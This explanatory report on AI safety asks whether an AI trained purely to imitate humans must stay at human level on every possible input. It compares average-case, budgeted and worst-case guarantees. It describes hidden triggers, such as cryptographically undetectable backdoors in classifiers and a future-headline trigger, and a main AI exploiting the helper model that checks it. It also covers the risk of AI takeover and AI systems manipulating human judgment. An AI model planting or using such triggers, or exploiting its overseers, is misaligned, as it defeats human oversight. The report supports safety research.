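# Must an AI Trained to Imitate Humans Stay at Human Level on Every Possible Input?

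## Imitation learners and the argument that they stay at human level

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it. The *demonstrator* is the person or large group of people whose behavior is recorded, and the trained system is called an *imitation learner*, or imitator. Engineers have applied the method to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and, more recently, text. It differs from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts toward whatever earned more. An imitation learner has only the demonstrations and, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, never observes a reward.

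Some researchers think imitators are safe, even very advanced ones, because a system trained to act as humans act will not do what no human could do. This report calls that claim the *human-level ceiling* and calls any output or course of action beyond human ability a *breach*. Whether the claim is a truism depends on the range of situations in which the imitator has to behave like a human, and the best-known version of the argument does not specify that range.

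### How an imitator works

Formally, an imitator is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each available action. The *input* is everything the imitator conditions on when it acts: instructions, documents, observations, and its own earlier outputs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, call such a function a policy and write it $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$. The demonstrator is also a policy, but an unknown one, and the aim of training is to match the imitator's probabilities to the demonstrator's.

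Next-word prediction is the most familiar case. Suppose the words "she put the kettle on the" occur a hundred times in a collection of human writing, and the next word is "stove" seventy times, "counter" twenty times and "table" ten times. Training adjusts the function's parameters a little at a time to raise the probability of the word the human wrote. The usual score is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities over all the records, and the best score for this input comes from giving "stove" a probability of 0.7, "counter" 0.2 and "table" 0.1. To produce a longer text, software draws a word from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the function again, so after the first word, part of the input is the imitator's own output.

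*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) classifies this procedure as a special case of behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the learner predicts the recorded action from the recorded situation. For a text predictor, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. Results about imitation learning in general therefore also apply to text predictors.

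### The simple argument

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the safety case. Cohen and Hutter want to rule out an AI system gaining total control over humanity, "to the point of making everyone defenseless", and then causing or allowing human extinction. Their argument can be laid out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction.
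2. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would, on both counts, be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
3. An advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well, and so will be hard to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator would therefore very likely not take total control and then cause or allow extinction.

This argument is attractive because a more powerful learner should get closer to its training target, which here is to be indistinguishable from a human. With many other kinds of AI, a more powerful system is more worrying. Cohen and Hutter argue that the burden is therefore on anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction to explain carefully how such training would go wrong. They rebut six explanations that others have offered, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator taking control of its behavior.

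Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and similar agents that plan over the long term. Developers train those agents "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Cohen and Hutter think that if such an agent is sufficiently competent, extinction is a likely outcome under plausible conditions. They conclude that regulators should restrict the spread of long-term planning agents and can safely treat imitators differently. If a regulator exempts imitators because they stay at human level, it matters a lot whether they always do or only usually do.

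Some researchers who want AI to surpass human level also think imitation imposes a ceiling. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating humans, on its own, likely cannot produce superhuman intelligence on many important tasks, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside human data. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They recommend reinforcement learning as a way past this limit. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton's agreement carries some weight because they have no stake in the safety argument. But their claim is about what imitators achieve in general, and it can explain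 why imitation is a poor route to new science without holding on every input.

A commenter named Matthew objected to the premise about human history on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of the paper. Matthew argued that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, and that there is "zero data" on what people would do with the power. Another commenter replied that very few people want that much power, or would seize vast resources without others' consent. Matthew would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could.

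The objection seems right as far as it goes. The historical record is good evidence about human abilities but much weaker evidence about human restraint, at least at that scale. Matthew still thinks imitators are probably safe, but because they will lack the power to take over. If he is right, the case for safety depends mostly on imitators staying within human ability. An imitator that exceeded it would be in a position no human has been in, and it would be hard to be confident that human-like motives would restrain it.

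### Pure imitators and the models of 2026

All of this concerns *pure imitators*, systems trained only to predict and reproduce what demonstrators do. The leading models of 2026 start out that way and are then trained further by reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as reward-trained agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". These models already exceed humans at some tasks. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein) records that the proof was found with Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies it as correct.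 Feats like this one do not refute a ceiling on pure imitators, because the reward training may account for them.

Even the first stage of training no longer consists only of imitating people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material. Observations of such systems therefore bear only by analogy on whether an AI trained purely to imitate people must stay at human level.

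### What "imitates well" leaves open

The premise that an advanced imitator "imitates humans well" leaves the inputs unspecified. Cohen and Hutter describe training a neural network on historical contexts, each paired with the action a human took in it, and then deploying it to predict human actions "in arbitrary contexts". Historical contexts are a tiny fraction of all possible contexts, and extending the claim of good imitation from them to the rest requires a separate argument.

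A little mathematics shows how much depends on that step. Write $D(x)$ for the *training distribution*, meaning how often each input $x$ turns up in the process that generated the records. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$ on that input, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the imitator's. With unlimited data, getting the best logarithmic score amounts to making this sum as small as possible:

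$$\sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The sum weights the divergence on each input by $D(x)$. Suppose an input makes up one part in a trillion of the distribution, and the imitator gives a probability of one in 500 million to what every human would do on it. The divergence there is about 20, which is a terrible imitation, but it adds only 0.00000000002 to the sum. Where $D(x)$ is zero, the imitator can do anything without changing the sum.

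Formal results about imitation have the same restriction. Foster and colleagues restate a standard result for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. After $n$ recorded runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate of at most roughly $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Doubling the data halves this bound, but the rate is an average over the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Foster and colleagues also note that small early deviations can lead a learner into other situations, where it imitates less accurately.

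The imitator extrapolates on inputs outside its data. It still returns probabilities, as it does for any input, but two functions that agree on every record can disagree completely about a string nobody has ever typed. The records don't distinguish between these functions, so which one training produces depends on things like the network's design and starting parameters.

The worry is that on some unfamiliar input, an imitator's extrapolated behavior might be more skilled than any human's. Unfamiliarity alone is no cause for alarm. Nearly every long email is a string that nobody had typed before, and text predictors handle most of them without trouble. Bad extrapolation doesn't always exceed human level either. Any human can produce gibberish, so an imitator that answers a strange input with gibberish is imitating badly but is still within human ability.

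Cohen and Hutter had already discussed the underlying problem in an earlier paper with Nanda. They objected to the common practice of splitting imitation learning into a training phase and a deployment phase, arguing that it "assumes away" the chance that contexts shift at deployment and make the training data less and less relevant. They proposed an imitator that keeps learning from the demonstrator while it acts. Most imitators do not work like that, and the simple argument is supposed to cover imitators in general.

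So the premise has at least two readings. An imitator might behave like a human on inputs similar to those in its data. This is plausible, since training pushes straight toward it, but then the conclusion covers only similar inputs. Or an imitator might behave like a human on every possible input, in which case the conclusion follows everywhere and nothing in the training procedure secures the premise. (Guarantees of intermediate strength lie between the two.)

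The idea of telling an imitator and a human apart is imprecise in the same way. Suppose an imitator is perfect except on one input in a billion. A judge who compares it with humans on a million ordinary inputs has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the difference, but a judge who can choose the inputs and search efficiently for the exception might find it quickly.

This difference between judges is the difference between two kinds of input. *Natural inputs*, such as a customer's email asking a shop for a refund, arise in ordinary use without being selected for their effect on the imitator. *Adversarial inputs* are those that a person, a program or a training process has selected for the unusual behavior they cause. For example, someone might write a program that appends millions of different strings to the refund email and keeps whichever string pushes the reply furthest from anything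 a shop assistant would write. The email with that string attached is adversarial because the program selected it for its effect. If a customer typed the same characters by accident, which is possible but extremely unlikely, the input would be natural.

A model's failure rate can change with the source of its inputs. Tests of current models illustrate this for imitation learners only by analogy, because the tests measure harmful assistance and the models are not pure imitators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts that attacker models generated under instructions to break the refusals of OpenAI's earlier models. Those earlier models refused less often on these prompts than Astra did, and OpenAI cautions that their scores are not representative of real production traffic.

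An imitator in use can receive inputs from four sources. Users write requests, other AI agents send messages and documents, and the environment returns observations, some of which result from the imitator's own recent actions. People also build optimization around imitators, for instance by searching over prompts or keeping the best of many outputs. For the safety argument to work, must the human-level ceiling hold only on inputs that occur naturally, on every possible input, or on something in between?

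## Average-case, worst-case and intermediate guarantees

Each range of inputs on which the human-level ceiling might have to hold calls for a different kind of guarantee. To compare these, write $b(x)$ for the probability that the imitator's response to input $x$ is a breach. Because an imitator draws its actions at random, $b(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (Deciding which responses are breaches is a separate problem, and a hard one on inputs that no human has met. For now, suppose that somebody can tell.)

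To illustrate the differences, suppose an imitator has a trillion ($10^{12}$) possible inputs, all equally likely in ordinary use. It always commits a breach on 1,000 of them, so $b(x) = 1$ for those inputs, and never does on the rest.

### The four guarantees

An *average-case guarantee* limits the probability of a breach when inputs come from a stated distribution $D$:

$$\sum_x D(x)\,b(x) \le \varepsilon$$

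In the example, the sum is $1{,}000 \times 10^{-12} = 10^{-9}$, or one breach per billion inputs. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much the imitator is used. The chance of at least one breach in $n$ independent queries is $1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^n$, which is about 0.1% for a million queries and about 63% for a billion.

The average also doesn't show how breaches are distributed across inputs. An imitator with $b(x) = 10^{-9}$ on every input has the same average as the one in the trillion-input example, but nobody can make it more likely to breach by choosing its inputs carefully. For this imitator, requiring two of three independent runs to agree on an action before it goes ahead reduces the chance of a breach to at most about $3 \times 10^{-18}$. In the trillion-input example, all three runs can fail together on each of the 1,000 bad inputs, so requiring agreement may not help.

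A *bounded-shift guarantee* lets the inputs come from some other distribution $D'$, as long as $D'$ makes no input more than $k$ times as likely as $D$ does:

$$\sum_x D'(x)\,b(x) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{whenever } D'(x) \le k\,D(x) \text{ for every } x$$

Every average-case guarantee comes with one of these for free. Since $b(x)$ is never negative, replacing $D'(x)$ with the larger quantity $k\,D(x)$ can only increase the sum:

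$$\sum_x D'(x)\,b(x) \;\le\; \sum_x k\,D(x)\,b(x) \;=\; k\sum_x D(x)\,b(x) \;\le\; k\varepsilon$$

So an average of at most $\varepsilon$ becomes at most $k\varepsilon$ under a $k$-fold shift. In the example, a millionfold shift can raise the probability of each bad input from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the thousand together make up $10^{-3}$ of the traffic. That is exactly $k\varepsilon$, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about $b$. At a billionfold shift, the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out.

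Ordinary use can produce shifts of that size. If a phrase occurs in one in ten billion inputs, and a company then puts it at the top of every request, inputs with that phrase become ten billion times as likely. No value of $k$ helps with an input that has zero probability under $D$, because $k$ times zero is zero.

A *budgeted guarantee* concerns a searcher instead of a distribution. Let $\mathcal{A}(q,t,z)$ be all the searchers who can try at most $q$ inputs, run at most $t$ steps of computation and start out with knowledge $z$. The guarantee is that for every searcher $A$ in that set,

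$$\Pr[\text{at least one input that } A \text{ tries causes a breach}] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the bad inputs in the example are scattered at random and a searcher has no information about where they are. The searcher can then do no better than guess, and a million guesses will find a bad input about 0.1% of the time. If the searcher learns that all 1,000 lie within a particular group of ten million inputs, ten thousand guesses within that group will find one about 63% of the time. Someone who already knows a bad input always succeeds on the first attempt.

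The budget has to limit what searchers know at the start, as well as their computation and attempts. For any bad input, there is a very short program that just prints it, using almost no computation and a single attempt. Without a limit on starting knowledge, some searcher would therefore find a bad input whenever one exists, and the definition would be equivalent to a worst-case guarantee.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses a case in which the searcher is itself an AI. A "main system" may find ways to exploit a "helper", another model that trains or checks it. The risk depends on the main system's computing resources, as in the definition above, and on its incentives. It is higher if the helper directly supplies the training signal, and lower if the main system pursues a goal that has little to do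 with the helper's output. A budgeted guarantee does not account for incentives. It covers even the searcher with the strongest incentive to find a breach, so it overstates the danger from one with a different goal.

A *worst-case guarantee* limits the probability of a breach on every possible input:

$$\max_x b(x) \le \varepsilon$$

The imitator in the example fails this as badly as possible, since the maximum is 1. Correcting its output on 999 of the 1,000 bad inputs would cut the average by a factor of 1,000 but leave the maximum at 1.

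A typical text predictor cannot meet a worst-case guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0$. It gives every possible next word at least a minute probability, so it has some chance of producing any text, including one that no human could have written. A sensible worst-case guarantee therefore sets $\varepsilon$ very small but above zero.

### Which guarantee implies which

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. A worst-case guarantee of $\varepsilon$ therefore gives an average-case guarantee of $\varepsilon$ under any distribution, and a bounded-shift guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for any $k$. Against a searcher it is weaker than it looks. Each attempt has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of success, so $q$ attempts have at most $q\varepsilon$, and with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ a billion attempts are enough to make that limit useless. (The same arithmetic applies to anyone who draws many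 outputs and keeps the most impressive one.)

A budgeted guarantee implies an average-case one, provided the searcher can draw inputs from $D$. Such a searcher could simply draw $q$ inputs from $D$, and the guarantee limits the probability that this succeeds to at most $\varepsilon$. The average chance of success per input therefore can't be much more than $\varepsilon/q$. For example, if a million attempts succeed with probability at most one in a thousand, the average is at most about one in a billion. The $k$-fold bound follows from this average.

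The reverse implications do not hold. An average-case or bounded-shift guarantee does not protect against a searcher who knows a bad input, because sending only that input is a trillionfold shift in the example. A bounded-shift guarantee becomes a worst-case guarantee, for inputs that $D$ can produce, only when $k$ is large enough to allow all the probability to fall on the rarest of them. A budgeted guarantee becomes a worst-case guarantee only when the searcher has unlimited knowledge and computing power.

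### Hidden triggers

Unlike worst-case guarantees, budgeted guarantees therefore don't cover bad inputs that no realistic searcher can find. Whether it is safe to ignore these inputs depends on the trigger, as two imaginary examples show.

The first is a thought experiment familiar to alignment researchers. Somebody multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, which has several hundred digits. An imitator behaves like a human on every input except those that contain the two primes, and on those it always commits a breach. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether two numbers multiply to the published product, but finding the primes from the product alone would take impractically long with known methods on ordinary computers. A searcher could therefore read the imitator's code, understand the rule completely and still be unable to write down an input that triggers a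 breach.

Here the budgeted guarantee holds with an $\varepsilon$ close to zero, while the worst-case guarantee fails. In practice the failure looks harmless, since users, other AI agents and the environment cannot find the factors either. But the budgeted guarantee lasts only until someone invents a faster factoring method or whoever chose the primes reveals them. After that, anyone can copy the factors into a prompt.

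Cryptographers have shown that a machine-learning model can contain something very like this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier, a model that approves or rejects applications. The company wants to sell approvals. Roughly, it can do so by adding a check for a digital signature, which others can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If tiny details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, encode a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves as it did before.

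Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. With the key, the company can make any application succeed by changing a few bits. Every input therefore has a bad input close to it, but bad inputs have "vanishing density" in the bank's ordinary data. The average-case guarantee is almost perfect, while the worst-case guarantee fails. The budgeted guarantee is almost perfect against anyone without the key but worthless against anyone who has it.

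The signature trigger is in one way better hidden than the prime factors, because someone who sees a working pair of factors can put them in any prompt, whereas someone who has collected many backdoored loan applications can resend the old ones but cannot make a new one. The proof for the signature scheme assumes that the bank can only query the classifier. For two simpler types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even given the full weights and training data. All of these results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

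These results concern classifiers that a dishonest trainer has tampered with. They are not evidence that honest imitation learning puts such triggers into a model. They do show that failing to find a trigger, however long the search, does not in general provide a worst-case guarantee.

The other trigger is a news headline. Suppose an imitator trained in 2026 behaves like a human until its input contains one particular headline, which a newspaper prints in 2030. Suppose also that there are $10^{15}$ plausible headlines. A searcher in 2026 with a billion attempts and no hint has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one, so a budgeted guarantee against that searcher looks excellent.

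Then the newspaper prints the headline. People paste the story into their requests, browsing tools load it, and copies of the imitator all over the world produce the same breach on the same morning. Nobody searched for the input or spent anything to find it. The average-case guarantee from 2026 doesn't help either, because a headline that goes from one input in $10^{15}$ to one in a thousand has become a trillion times as likely.

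The two triggers differ in who or what can supply the input. Prime factors are about as hard for the world to produce as they are for a searcher, but headlines appear without anyone searching for them. A budgeted guarantee therefore covers real use only if the searcher in its definition is at least as resourceful as every source of the imitator's inputs, including the passage of time. Most people setting a budget would think of an attacker, and a budget based on an attacker is the wrong one for the headline trigger.

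One proposal for closing the gap is to let the searcher describe a bad input without producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* attributes this idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and calls the descriptions "pseudo-inputs". An example is "an input that contains the prime factors of this number". Christiano's first condition is that the searcher should easily find a description on which the system behaves unacceptably, if one exists. His second is that it should still be "easy enough" for the system never to behave unacceptably on any description. The second condition excludes descriptions like "a distribution over inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", because they assume the failure they are supposed to test for.

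A guarantee over descriptions could cover both triggers, so it would be much stronger than an ordinary budgeted guarantee, and it wouldn't require anyone to list every input. It would require a testing method that can determine what an imitator would do on an input that nobody can write down.

### Average performance minus the worst catastrophe

A developer could demand different guarantees for different kinds of failure. Christiano suggested something like this in 2018, in the comments on *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018). The FAQ explains Christiano's plans for building AI assistants, and he endorsed it as a reasonable account. The plans include both imitation learning and reward training, so the exchange is not specifically about pure imitators.

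Christiano accepted that a model can perform poorly on data unlike its training data. Most errors can be fixed by retraining the model on the new data. Retraining can't fix a catastrophic failure, which he defined as "a failure that we can never recover from", even if it happens in the laboratory. He hoped to find a model that performs well on average and never fails catastrophically.

Another commenter turned the two requirements into a formula, in order to criticize it. For a policy $\pi$ that receives an observation $o$ and chooses an action $a$, the formula is:

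$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p,\; a \sim \pi(o)}\big[f(o,a)\big] \;-\; \max_{o \in O}\, c\big(o, \pi(o)\big)$$

The left-hand term is an average-case requirement. It measures average performance by using $f$ to score the results of the policy's actions on observations drawn from a distribution $p$. The right-hand term is a worst-case requirement. It measures the worst catastrophe, according to $c$, over every observation in the set $O$, however improbable. In the trillion-input example, if $f$ measures likeness to a human and $c$ equals $b$, the 1,000 bad inputs barely affect the average but incur the full catastrophe penalty.

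The commenter objected that real stakes do not split up so neatly. One wrong character can ruin a program that is otherwise correct, but makes no difference to one that is already broken. If several copies of an AI have to meet, it may not matter where they go as long as they all go to the same place. In cases like these, the value of an action depends on what the policy does elsewhere, and neither term captures that.

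The commenter also doubted that avoiding catastrophe could be separated from the rest of the task when an AI is helping with something as large as preventing nuclear war, because it is then "intrinsic to all the reasoning the AI is doing". Splitting the work into many small decisions and taking votes protects against independent mistakes, but the more likely problem is that many decisions go wrong together because the AI's picture of the world is wrong.

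Christiano agreed that the risk of catastrophe can't be split off and admitted to having spoken carelessly. But Christiano said the catastrophe term was meant to stop a few decisions from mattering so much that the average became meaningless, not to fix every weakness of an average. Christiano considered being predictable enough to coordinate with other copies a separate skill, like being good at chess.

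The objection seems correct if the formula is meant as a full account of what people want from an AI. It is a weaker objection to a human-level ceiling, which concerns one kind of failure and doesn't have to measure everything of value. But part of it also applies to the ceiling, because $b(x)$, like the catastrophe term, covers only one observation at a time. If a breach can be spread over many actions that are each harmless alone, limiting $b(x)$ on every input will not prevent it.

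Another question in the same discussion was which distribution to average over, since a very advanced AI might face tasks nobody can foresee. Christiano proposed collecting the tasks the system actually meets and continuing to train on them, rather than fixing a distribution in advance. Performance would then be good on average over a long sequence of tasks. Christiano added that a system trained for a while and then deployed could do arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data. This applies to an imitator whose training stops at deployment. An average-case guarantee for it covers the distribution $D$ its developers chose, but doesn't establish how long $D$ will match the inputs it receives.

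### Outputs, sequences of actions and events

A guarantee can limit the probability that a single output is a breach, that a whole sequence of actions is one, or that some event happens in the world. Even under the strictest worst-case guarantee, a limit on one of these probabilities may not limit the others.

Part of extending a guarantee from single outputs to sequences is easy. If each output has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being a breach, whatever came before it, then a sequence of $T$ outputs has at most a $T\varepsilon$ chance of containing one. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and ten thousand outputs, the bound is one in a hundred thousand.

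The harder case is a sequence of outputs that exceeds human ability even though no single output does. Suppose a strong chess player finds the best move half the time. A human could then make any one of the best moves, but the probability of finding forty in a row, if each is independent, is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. A system that always played the best move would pass any test that examined its moves one by one, yet it would play better than any human. An imitator that matched the player's probabilities exactly would not do this, because it would also miss the best move half the time. So a guarantee meant to keep sequences at human level has to limit how often the imitator produces each output, not just check that a human could have produced it.

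Events are further removed, because they depend on what an output is connected to. MCAS, a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, could push the plane's nose down automatically, and it played a central part in two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. According to *assurance cases*, a page on safety arguments from the research institute SRI International, the software as far as anyone knows "behaved correctly according to its requirements". The faults lay in its conception and design. It could move the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, further than people generally realized, and the force of the air could then make it difficult or impossible for the pilots to move it back. A guarantee that the program's outputs met their specification would have been true but would not have prevented the crashes.

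The same can happen with an imitator that never exceeds human ability. A million copies of it could send a million emails within a minute and start a run on a bank, though no single email would be a breach, because any competent person could have written it. A breach can also be harmless, such as a proof that no human could have found but that stays in an unread file.

A simple inequality connects the levels. Let $E$ be an event such as the loss of human control, and $B$ the occurrence of any breach, in a single output or in a sequence. Then

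$$\Pr(E) \;\le\; \Pr(B) + \Pr(E \mid \text{no } B)$$

Every guarantee in this section limits only $\Pr(B)$, whether it applies to outputs or to sequences, but Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about $E$. To reach that conclusion from a human-level ceiling, they also need the remaining term to be small, and their premise that no human has ever gained total control is evidence for that. This evidence is good for one imitator working at human speed but weaker for millions of copies running at once, which could each stay within human ability and still together do what no person has had the means to do.

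## What counts as human behavior on an input no human has met

A worst-case guarantee must cover the imitator's response to every possible input, including some that no person has ever received and some that no person could. The breach probability $b(x)$ is undefined on those inputs until someone decides what to compare the responses with. There are at least three possible comparisons, and they give different results on strange inputs.

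### Three standards

The *demonstrator standard* is the strictest. It requires the imitator to give each response to an input about as often as the demonstrator would, so that $\pi(a \mid x)$ stays close to $p(a \mid x)$. The looser *any-human standard* requires only that at least one human, given the same input, would respond that way with more than a negligible probability. A response meets the *capability standard* if some human, given the same input and a stated amount of time, help and equipment, could produce one as good, even if no human would actually respond that way.

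The capability standard must exclude luck, because someone hitting keys at random has some chance of typing any text. The human in the comparison must also see only the task, not the answer, because people can copy out proofs they could never have found.

In the example of the customer's email asking a shop for a refund, suppose the demonstrator is an assistant who always either grants the refund or asks for the receipt. A reply that insults the customer fails the demonstrator standard but passes the any-human standard, because some shop assistants would write it. A reply that ignores the refund and gives a sound plan for burgling the shop next door probably fails both standards, but it passes the capability standard because burglars make such plans.

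Cohen and Hutter's simple argument uses more than one of these standards. They call an imitator that took over the world a poor imitation of "any human", but they describe the target of training as indistinguishability from humans, which is closer to the demonstrator standard. When they rebut one of the opposing arguments, they appeal to what humans are "not able" to do. Switching between the standards does little harm on ordinary inputs, because a reply that a competent shop assistant would write meets all three.

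### Gibberish and documents nobody could finish

Suppose someone sends the imitator a line of random letters that nobody has typed before. The records contain no human response to it, but the demonstrator standard still has a clear meaning, because anyone can show the line to the demonstrator and see the response. The demonstrator would presumably ask what the sender meant. An imitator that answered with more gibberish would fail that standard but pass the other two.

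A well-encrypted message looks like random letters, though. Suppose one encodes a question about a meeting, and the imitator, without the key, replies "Yes, see you at noon". A child could write that sentence, but no human without the key could have worked out that it was the right reply. Guessing even twenty random letters would succeed about once in $2 \times 10^{28}$ attempts. Whether a response is a breach therefore depends on the input as well as the output, even under the capability standard. A judge who mistook the message for gibberish would see nothing remarkable in the reply.

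Very long documents cause a different problem. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 833 days to read a hundred million words. Suppose an imitator receives a document of that length and replies within a minute that a figure on page 9 contradicts one on page 200,000. The demonstrator would probably have refused the task, skimmed the first chapter, or searched for a few keywords. With two and a half years and good notes, the demonstrator might have found the contradiction. A thousand readers could finish the document in a day, but the two pages would probably go to different readers, who would have to compare notes to notice the contradiction.

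Each of these is a human response to the document under a particular arrangement for reading it, so none is *the* human response. Whether the imitator's reply is a breach depends on that arrangement. On ordinary inputs there is no need to specify the arrangement, because the records already reflect one.

### Inputs on which human judgment fails

A message crafted to manipulate its reader is easy to classify. Suppose a fraudster writes an email that would persuade most payments clerks to send money to the wrong account. A perfect imitation of one of those clerks would send it too. That response is within the ceiling on all three standards, because the demonstrator would have sent the money, other humans would have sent it, and humans can send it.

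Inputs like this matter more if people are vulnerable to many of them, and the most precise evidence on that comes from vision. Tiny changes to an image, computed from a neural network's parameters, can make the network mistake one object for another while people notice nothing. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gave early evidence that human vision has a similar weakness, which researchers had mostly assumed it did not. Most subjects became less accurate on images altered this way. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts that loss at about 10%, with images on screen for 60 to 70 milliseconds. Perhaps that was too brief for slower visual processing to correct a first impression. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) reports success rates above 50% in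 shifting people's judgments from human to monkey, from monkey to human, and from visual noise to human.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much larger effect. Gaziv and colleagues used "robustified" networks, which had gone through adversarial training, where a program keeps altering the training images to cause mistakes and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. They then searched for small changes to animal photographs that would alter these networks' answers, and showed the changed photographs to people.

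They measured the size of a change $\delta$ by its Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The sum includes all 150,528 color values in an image, each between 0 and 1. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. Gaziv and colleagues capped most of their changes at 30, which would alter each value by about 0.08 if spread evenly. They recruited 119 subjects online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the subject then chose one of nine animal categories.

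With changes of size 30 computed from a robustified network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular other animal, subjects chose that animal 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when they were random or computed from an ordinary network. The supplement to the conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives error rates of 11.6% on clean images and 13.4% on images with random changes of size 30. In a follow-up with changes of size 20, the disruption persisted even when subjects saw the images for 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't seem to explain it.

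The noise control matters most here. Changes chosen by a search affected people a great deal, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. People therefore also respond differently to natural and adversarial inputs.

Several facts limit what this result shows. Gaziv and colleagues note on their project page that studies of attacks on networks typically use changes of size 3 or less, so the changes in this experiment were ten times larger. People also needed changes about twice as large as comparable networks did to be disrupted equally. Subjects had to choose one of nine animals, so they couldn't answer that a picture was an altered photograph of a dog.

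It is also unclear how many of the answers were mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the study and related work, describes a search against an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. The search deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Someone who reads the resulting 7 as a 7 is correct. Similarly, some of the altered dog pictures may have become pictures of cats, and there is no obvious way to decide what a picture shows except by what people see in it. People don't always agree, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images near the boundaries between a network's categories to find ones that different people see differently. If the demonstrator sees a cat in such an image and another person sees a dog, the answer "dog" fails the demonstrator standard but passes the any-human standard.

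### Wei Dai's argument about human values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argues that the weakness people show with pictures of animals probably extends to their values. Learned systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, especially inputs optimized to make them fail. Human minds consist at least partly of learned components, which evolution put together without foresight. Dai therefore expects people to behave sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, with unclear boundaries and a lot of bad behavior outside it.

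One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Human moral instincts didn't develop in situations like this, and Dai doubts that they deserve any trust here. Refusing to shut the game down isn't automatically safe either, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

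Dai worries that AI systems could supply such inputs by accident. A system trying to find what people most want could, in effect, be searching for whatever their judgment overrates. It could also produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. Deliberate manipulation is easier still, because a manipulator can measure success by whether the target changes their mind. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

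One reply is that people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange and distrust their first reaction. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe. Dai cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where mere humans manipulated people despite both checks. Another commenter asked how a person's values could be mistaken, given that they are the standard for judging mistakes. The fraud case doesn't raise that problem, because the clerk would call the payment a mistake the next morning.

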